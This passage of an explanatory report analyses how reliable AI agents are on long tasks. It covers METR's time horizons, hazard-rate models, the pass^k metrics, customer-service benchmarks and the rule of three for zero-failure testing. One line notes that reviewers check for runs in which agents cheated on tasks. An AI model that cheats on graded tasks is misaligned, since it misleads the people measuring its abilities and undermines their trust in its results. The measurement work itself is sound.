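Another way to study long runs is to compare short tasks with long ones. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, did this on a large scale, with 23,392 runs of 396 tasks by ten open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Kimi K2.5. They sorted the tasks into buckets by how long a person would need. With the standard agent software, average results were:

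| | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores halved, while document scores barely changed. One reason is that the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably predict how many steps it needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

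The buckets also hold different kinds of work. A short software task might be to fix one faulty function, while a very long one might be to convert a program to a newer version of its programming language. An agent could do worse on the long task because each step is harder, so the fall in accuracy does not isolate the effect of compounding errors.

When errors cluster in the same runs, more runs are error-free than if the errors were independent. If each of two steps fails 10% of the time and the covariance between failures is 0.01, the covariance formula gives 82% of runs with no error, against 81% under independence. Khanal and colleagues argue instead that correlated errors make success fall faster than the product rule predicts, because a confused agent stays confused. Their formula gives an upper limit of 81.1% for the two-step example, which is below 82%, so it cannot be right.

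Most of their results do not show the faster fall either. They assume a task of 30 to 120 minutes has four times as many steps as a short one, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. They point to Qwen3 30B, which completed 22% of the longer tasks when the rule predicts 33%. But eight of the ten models beat the prediction. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model completed 63%, compared with a prediction of about 30%.

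GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. The paper interprets this as a sign of correlated errors. A simpler explanation is that the very long runs had harder tasks, because an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time for errors to build up.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, kept the kind of work more constant. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens a task by adding subtasks. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet more than 3,100 times in total, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. Success rates dropped sharply in every setting, after only a few added subtasks for web tasks but later for operating-system and database tasks. On the robot tasks, the GPT-5 model's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and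 7% as the tasks got longer, and Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

Compounding alone would cause a much smaller drop, since four independent subtasks with a 93% success rate each would all succeed 75% of the time. But subtasks are rarely independent. In one run, the agent sent an arm to pick up a second cube while it was still holding the first, a mistake that can't happen in a single-cube task. The agent also had to write its whole plan before the robot moved, so it could not react to anything that went wrong.

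The web and operating-system results probably exaggerate the drop. Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, and a model will usually fail some of those on a second try even at their original length.

### Runs that derail

Some runs fail more from a loss of direction than from a wrong step. In one of the web runs from Wang and colleagues, the agent needed the total of a cancelled order. It found the figure, $365.42, but decided to open the video games page before reporting it. It kept leaving the orders page until it reached the step limit, and never gave the answer.

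Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. Their main evidence is Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures did not clearly coincide with the model's context window filling up.

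One benchmark is a narrow basis for a general claim, but the results from Khanal and colleagues are consistent with it. On very long tasks, the ten models averaged 0.59 in partial credit and completed 53% of runs. Since a completed run earns full credit, the failed runs must have earned only about 13% of the available credit on average, compared with 15% to 21% in the other three buckets. Most failed runs therefore fell far short of full credit, so partial credit and completion differed by only 5 to 10 points.

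Detecting derailment automatically is difficult. Khanal and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how varied the agent's last five tool calls are, and count a "meltdown" when it rises above 1.711 bits. With five calls, that requires at least four different tools. An agent that keeps repeating one failing command has an entropy of zero and is never counted. Two of the best-performing models had the highest meltdown rates on very long tasks, 19% for DeepSeek V3 and 13% for MiniMax M2.5. The researchers attribute this to ambitious strategies that sometimes go wrong, but the measure may just be detecting agents that use many tools. The researchers had not yet tested it against runs labelled by people.

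Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the planted-error experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) provides some evidence on more capable models, using repeated runs of the same tasks from two versions of METR's test data to estimate how the hazard rate changes during a task. It finds no evidence that the rate falls. In the older data, all five frontier models that it could analyse this way showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer data, three of five did, but none did when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on. The signs of a rising rate also depend on an assumption about how short and long tasks are related, so it is still unclear whether the best agents become more error-prone as they work.

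## Success rate against task length

Recording whether an agent finished a task is easier than finding the moment when it went wrong. METR gives agents tasks that take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours or more, and estimates how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Its main result is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Most zero-failure tasks need a much higher success rate. The 99% time horizon could be a seventieth of the 50% figure or less than a thousandth of it, depending on which curve describes how the agent's success rate falls with task length.

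### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025, in a paper first titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. By early 2026, METR had enlarged the set of tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR hires professionals in the relevant fields and times them on the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

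Each agent then attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated.

METR next fits a curve to the agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve because it is an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's passes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to tasks that are similar to many others in the set.

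The time horizon at any other success rate p comes from solving the same equation for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, if h is one hour and β is 1, the agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, was close to this, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

Difficulty here is measured by how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

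METR also counts only coherent tasks that don't split easily into independent pieces. It would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many zero-failure tasks, such as a batch of a thousand payments, do split this way, so an agent's failure rate on very short tasks matters more for them than the longest task it can finish.

### Results up to November 2026

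*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reported 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

METR needed harder tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy for the best models. In May 2026 it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also added more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

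Horizons at 80% are much shorter than those at 50%, roughly a fifth as long in the original paper. The table shows four models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as quoted by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from a March 2026 METR note on its modelling assumptions.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
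| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

If the original ratio of 5 holds for a model with a 27-hour horizon, that model's 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours. With the ratio for Opus 4.6, it is about 2.7 hours. Both numbers are extrapolated from older models, not measured.

Confusing 50% and 80% time horizons can lead to large errors. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolated from a general index of AI capability to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, and contrasted it with far shorter horizons on work inside AI companies. Two months later, METR measured a 50% horizon of about the same length, which suggests that the extrapolation was much too high even for test tasks.

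### The half-life model

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but does not explain it. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

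P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the product rule applied to minutes instead of steps, and the 50% time horizon h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's work.

Ord judged that the model fitted the original data about as well as METR's curve, although it has one fitted parameter per agent and METR's curve has two. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, within the margin of error.

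It also explains why the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, with the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Halving the failure rate at every point in a task stretches the curve to twice its length, so the horizon doubles at every success rate.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one subtask can fail the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes. He claimed that the data gave no good reason to assume anything more complicated than a constant failure rate, but not that the rate was exactly constant.

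### Hamilton's analysis and Ord's change of mind

Gus Hamilton provided such a reason in early 2026. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, which studies how long people or machines last before they die or fail. It can be written as

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The new number k, called the shape, determines how the hazard rate changes along the curve. If k = 1, the rate is constant and the formula is the same as the half-life model. The rate rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.

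Hamilton's estimates of k were mostly around 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the hazard was probably not constant, because k was below 1 for every model by a statistically significant margin. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He also noted that k had changed little as models improved. Better models had a lower hazard rate along the whole curve, which again lengthens every horizon by the same factor.

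A lower k raises the predicted success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and reduces it on shorter ones. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. For zero-failure tasks, overestimating reliability on short tasks is the more serious error.

### From 27 hours at 50% to minutes at 99%

The difference between the models is easiest to see by working out a 99% horizon. Solving the Weibull formula for t gives

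t = h × (log₂(1/p))^(1/k)

For p = 0.99, log₂(1/p) is 0.0145. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours (1,620 minutes) and a constant hazard, its 99% horizon is 1,620 × 0.0145 = 23 minutes. If k is 0.6, the multiplier becomes 0.0145^(1/0.6) = 0.00086, and the 99% horizon is 1.4 minutes.

The table adds other success rates and a column for METR's log-logistic curve. That column uses the average slope from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is equivalent to a β of 0.87 in the formula above.

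| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, average slope | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 h | 27 h | 27 h |
| 80% | 8.7 h | 5.4 h | 4.1 h |
| 90% | 4.1 h | 2.1 h | 1.2 h |
| 99% | 23 min | 8 min | 1.4 min |
| 99.9% | 2.3 min | 33 s | 2 s |

Everything below the first row is extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

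The gap between the columns grows with the success rate, from a factor of about two at 80% to more than ten at 99%. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% requires a task about 10 times shorter under a constant hazard, 14 times shorter under the log-logistic curve and 47 times shorter under the Weibull.

Results near the 50% mark do not show which curve is right. Ord reports that the log-logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long. The table shows a smaller difference, about sixfold, because both of its curves start from the same 50% horizon and have typical slopes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

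In 2025 Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would take about four years to reach the length of the present 50% horizon, assuming a constant hazard and a doubling every seven months. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about 22 months, or about three years if the hazard instead follows a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. If they do, their growth would be easier to predict than their present length, but METR has not measured either.

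### Why a mix of tasks looks like a falling hazard

The title of Ord's second essay suggests that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. METR's data cannot show this directly, because the method does not record when a run failed. The method compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, and the survival models treat the longer tasks as continuations of the shorter ones.

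A falling hazard can come simply from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks, at every length, are of a hard type on which the agent has a half-life of two hours. On the other half, which are easy, it has a half-life of 32 hours. Its hazard is constant on both types. The pooled success rates are:

| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 25% | 92% | 58% |
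| 8 h | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 16 h | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

The success rate falls from 58% at four hours to 45% at eight. If the same share of surviving runs failed every hour, it would fall to 34%, the square of 58%. The actual rate is higher because most of the successes at four hours were on easy tasks, where success falls slowly. In the first hour, an average of 16% of runs fail. By the seventeenth hour, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and only about 2% of them fail per hour.

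The pooled hazard can fall in this way even if the agent becomes more error-prone during every task. Suppose both types of task in the example have a rising hazard, with a Weibull shape of 1.5 and half-success lengths still two and 32 hours. The agent then fails 11% of all runs in the first hour and about 2% of the remaining runs in the seventeenth. On the easy tasks alone, its failure rate rises from 0.4% per hour to 2.3% over the same period.

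Ord's first essay raised the possibility of mixed difficulty, and there is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian looked at all the sets of repeated runs by the same agent on the same task. If the chance of success depended only on the agent and the task's length, about 60% of these sets would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

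The falling hazard is therefore compatible with *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, which found no fall within a task. It also weakens Ord's original argument for a constant hazard, since we can infer little about any one task from a curve for pooled tasks.

The pooled curve can overestimate or underestimate an agent's reliability on a particular zero-failure task. An agent with 50% success at a given length might complete a particular task of that length almost every time or never. A 99% horizon is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how many short tasks the agent always fails. An agent with a 1% failure rate on five-minute tasks may fail at random on each task about once in a hundred attempts, or it may always fail one task in a hundred and always complete the others. In the second case, someone who knows which tasks to avoid can use the agent safely.

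### How much the figures depend on the analysis

The curves also depend on which tasks METR includes and how it treats their lengths. METR's March 2026 note tested a range of alternatives on Claude Opus 4.6, whose results were the most sensitive because it was closest to the limit of the old task set:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
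| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Use the same slope for all agents | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |

Surprisingly, improving the agent's record in the second row shortened its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which would be almost impossible under a steep log-logistic curve. The standard fit is therefore shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon, because there are few very long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve. Without the short failures, a steeper curve fits and the 50% horizon falls.

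METR predicted results on tasks left out of the fit most accurately when it used one slope for all agents. With that shared slope, the ratio between the two horizons for Opus 4.6 falls back to about 5. The apparent widening of the ratio from 4 to 10 may therefore be due more to the curve-fitting than to a decline in reliability relative to ability.

Errors in task lengths are hard to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The adjustment in the last row is very uncertain.

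METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, and all the alternatives in the table fall within that interval.

One of METR's alternatives to its standard curve multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995, so that an agent is expected to fail at least one attempt in 200 however short the task. This hardly changes the middle of the curve, and it predicted left-out results about as well as the standard version. But it gives the agent no 99.9% time horizon, because predicted success never exceeds 99.5%. METR cannot rule this out with the data it used for its headline figures.

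Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the shape of the relationship from results on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was almost flat between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's, mainly for models with 50% horizons of two to 15 minutes.

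Today's best agents have 50% horizons far above the flat region, but two of the three estimates of their 99% horizon, 23 minutes and eight minutes, fall inside it. If an agent's success rate is almost the same on two-minute tasks as on 30-minute ones, a tiny change in that rate can move its 99% horizon across the whole region. A single number for that horizon would then be of little use, and reporting the success rate at each task length would be more useful.

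Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, but they warn that the relationship between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than 30 hours, so future doublings may not be comparable with past ones.

### How reliable people are on the same tasks

People fail at METR's tasks too, so a 50% success rate is not as poor as it sounds. In the human results that Ord examined, people completed about half of the tasks that were around 90 minutes long and more than 20% of those that were 12 hours long. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed only 6% of the 12-hour tasks.

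For someone choosing between a person and an agent, the fair comparison is with how often people succeed at the same length of task. The next table compares Weibull curves for people and for AI agents, assuming that both have the same 50% horizon:

| Task length | AI agents (shape 0.6) | People (shape 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 96% | 88% |
| 1/8 of it | 82% | 73% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% |
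| 8 times as long | 9% | 22% |

The people in METR's tests do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than an agent with the same 50% horizon. But the best agents now have a longer horizon than those people. With a 27-hour horizon and a shape parameter of 0.6, an agent would complete about 65% of 12-hour tasks, roughly three times the human rate. The comparison is rough because the human results come from the original tasks and the 27-hour figure comes from the new ones.

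People's failures also affect the time horizon. METR calculates task lengths from successful attempts only, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. However, a task that many people fail is probably harder than it appears from successful attempts alone. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised AI time horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

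However, the human results probably understate what a suitable person can do. METR's testers were skilled but new to each task, and some would have done better with more background knowledge. The slow decline in their success rate may also come from pooling stronger and weaker people, just as mixed tasks can produce a falling hazard for agents. Extending the human Weibull curve (50% horizon of 90 minutes, shape of 0.37) to 99% success gives an absurd horizon of about 0.06 seconds.

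Research on human reliability, cited in METR's note, provides better evidence on short tasks. It suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. At one failure in 200, a person would complete 100 such tasks in a row without a mistake only 61% of the time. Organisations that need all 100 to be right therefore add checks and chances to correct mistakes. A fair test would give both the agent and the person this support, since comparing an unaided agent with a well-supervised employee partly measures the supervision.

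Even then, an agent that does better than people may not be reliable enough. If a payment system can tolerate only one wrong transfer in 100,000, an agent that makes one in 1,000 is unsuitable, even if the clerk it would replace makes one in 200.

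## Repeated runs and the evidence needed for a low failure rate

To find out whether an agent makes one wrong transfer in 1,000 or one in 100,000, someone has to run it many times and count the failures. Repeated runs also show whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time, which can't be determined from an average score.

### At least one success, or success every time

Testers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks in a benchmark, and both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1.

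When automatic tests can identify a correct attempt, programmers can use pass@k because they can discard the other attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work where every attempt affects a customer.

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and records c successes. The obvious estimate of pass^k is the success rate c/n raised to the power k, but with few runs this is too high on average. For k = 2, the average excess is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the agent's true success rate on the task. *τ-bench* avoids the bias by counting groups of runs. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(c, k) of those groups contain only successes, so

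pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Similarly, C(n − c, k) of the groups contain only failures, and every other group has at least one success:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Eight runs of a task, for example, form 28 pairs. If an agent succeeds in six of the runs, 15 pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 54% and pass@2 is 96%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56% for pass^2. The formulas need at least k runs of each task.

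Two agents with the same average can have very different results on both measures. Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of success on every task:

| Attempts at each task | Steady agent: all succeed | Steady agent: at least one succeeds | Erratic agent: all succeed | Erratic agent: at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
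| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 13% | 97% |
| 8 | 60% | 60% | 1.7% | 99.9% |

A user who can recognise a correct result and discard the others would do better with the erratic agent, which solves almost everything within eight attempts. If every attempt takes effect, the steady agent is safer, as long as the user knows which tasks to give it.

However, pass^k only measures repeats of the same task. If a manager picks eight different tasks at random, the steady agent completes them all only if it can do all eight. The chance of that is 0.6^8, or 1.7%, the same as for the erratic agent. A high pass^k is therefore better evidence that an agent can repeat one procedure reliably than that it can complete a zero-failure task made up of many different steps.

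Real agents fall between these extremes. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. Over METR's usual six runs, that gives a pass^6 of about 33% and a pass@6 of about 67%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have a pass^6 of 1.6% and a pass@6 of 98.4%, so GPT-5 is closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. But six successes out of six don't prove that a task is safe to hand over, because an agent with a 90% success rate gets that result more than half the time.

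### Customer-service tests, old and new

In *τ-bench*, the agent handles a simulated customer's request, such as a refund or a change to a booking. It has to follow the company's policy and leave the database in the right state. The best agents of 2024 completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the retail tasks, their pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight runs, was below 25%.

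Those scores are now out of date. The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, added telecoms support tasks in which the customer can also use tools. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3% and GPT-5.4 scores 98.9%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. But even a 99.3% success rate would be too low for some uses. If failures were independent, an agent with that rate would complete 100 cases without a failure only about half the time.

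Harder tests still show a large gap between one success and many. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describes Thinkingbox, a Microsoft benchmark of 507 business procedures in areas such as retail, car insurance and IT support. Its checks examine the final state of the company's records and reject missing, wrong or extra changes. The table compares the published results with those of an agent that has the same average but an equal chance of success on every task:

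| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts | All 20 if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.001% |

Both models' results are far more consistent than those in the last column, so their failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. The models differ much more in consistency than in average score. Opus 5 leads by 9 points on a single attempt and by 30 points on 20 attempts.

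*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the single-attempt success rate. This ratio is the chance that, after one success on a randomly chosen task, the next k − 1 attempts at that task also succeed. For 20 attempts it is 71% for Opus 5 and 31% for Kimi-K3, so one successful demonstration is much better evidence of repeated success for Opus 5 than for Kimi-K3. Ratios for different values of k are not comparable, so these figures can't be compared with those in *SEATauBench*, which uses three attempts.

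Guy also reports that many failed runs made valid changes to the records and ended normally. An operator who watched only for crashes or rejected commands would have missed these failures.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions leaves out other things that matter to a user, such as whether the agent copes with a reworded request or can tell when it has failed. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define twelve metrics in four groups:

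| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined measure of both, the Brier score |
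| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the worst violation is when it does |

The final version of the paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested them on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Their protocol called for five runs of each task, plus further runs on five rewordings of the instructions. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing.

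The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time can have a good average even if it causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and very small ones on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results website, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

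Progress also varied by metric. Most models already handled tool failures well, and newer ones were better calibrated. But rewording the instructions still lowered some models' accuracy, and on GAIA the newer models were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

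### What outcome consistency measures

Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise the scores. This choice affects the comparison between accuracy and reliability, as the formula for outcome consistency shows.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, the variance of its yes-or-no results is p(1 − p). The variance is greatest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The metric divides the variance by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1:

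1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

An earlier version, set out in Princeton's *Methodology*, used a different calculation. With five runs, the two versions give:

| Successes in five runs | Current score | Earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 0 |

The earlier formula divided each task's sample variance, which for five runs is 1.25 × p(1 − p), by p(1 − p). The ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, which gave a score of −0.25 that the software raised to zero. Princeton attributes the problem to the use of the sample variance, but correcting that alone would have made the ratio 1 and left the score for these tasks at zero. The score became informative because the researchers also replaced the divisor with 0.25, the maximum value of p(1 − p).

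The earlier score had a plain meaning, the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. In their companion essay, Rabanser and colleagues reported that it ranged from 30% to 75%. The new score ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents on the current website, but these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the two scores are defined differently. The new score is also too high for erratic agents when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of zero.

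Both versions give the highest possible score to an agent that always fails. In Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy and one with 79.2% accuracy both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

Averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks gives 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2), because the average of p is pass^1 and the average of p² is pass^2. Outcome consistency therefore measures how far the success rate falls when the agent has to succeed twice instead of once, not how often it succeeds twice.

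The difference matters when comparing two generations of a model. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.80, while its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5% and 0.83. Consistency barely changed, but the chance of succeeding twice in a row (pass^2) rose from about 54% to about 74%, roughly as much as accuracy did. The pass^2 figures are calculated from the accuracy and consistency figures, with a correction for the small number of runs.

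The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore evidence about the kind of failures that remain. Agents still give different results on the same request, and they often can't tell which results are wrong. But the finding doesn't show that agents fail about as often as they used to on tasks that allow no failures.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but they argue that present agents are far from that point. In their essay, they estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of failures stops mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

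Progress can be fast even if each stage is equally difficult. Suppose METR's 3.6-month doubling time for time horizons reflects a halving of the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length. A tenfold cut then takes 12 months, so an agent with 80% accuracy would reach 99.9% in about 2.3 years and 99.999% in about 4.3 years. These estimates extrapolate from one set of mostly software tasks, and the remaining failures may be harder to remove. Someone would also have to measure the agent's accuracy to know whether it had reached either figure.

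### What a run without failures proves

Suppose an agent completes n runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −2.996. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

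q ≈ 3 / n

When a system completes a series of test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of 1% takes 300 clean runs, a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or higher would produce 300 clean runs at most 5% of the time. It describes the method, so it is not the probability that this particular agent fails less than 1% of the time.

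Failures during the test don't make a low limit impossible, but they raise the number of runs required:

| Failures in the test | Runs needed for a limit of 1% | Runs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 775 | about 7,750 |

A good agent can easily fail the strictest version of the test, which allows no failures in 300 runs. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

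The tester also has to decide the number of runs in advance and report all of them. A tester who restarts the count after each failure will eventually see 300 clean runs in a row, even from an agent that fails 1% of the time. This takes about 1,900 runs on average. If ten teams each test such an agent 300 times, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a clean record to publish.

The same arithmetic applies to successes, so an agent that fails 300 attempts at a dangerous task might still succeed almost once in 100.

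### Varied tasks and correct grading

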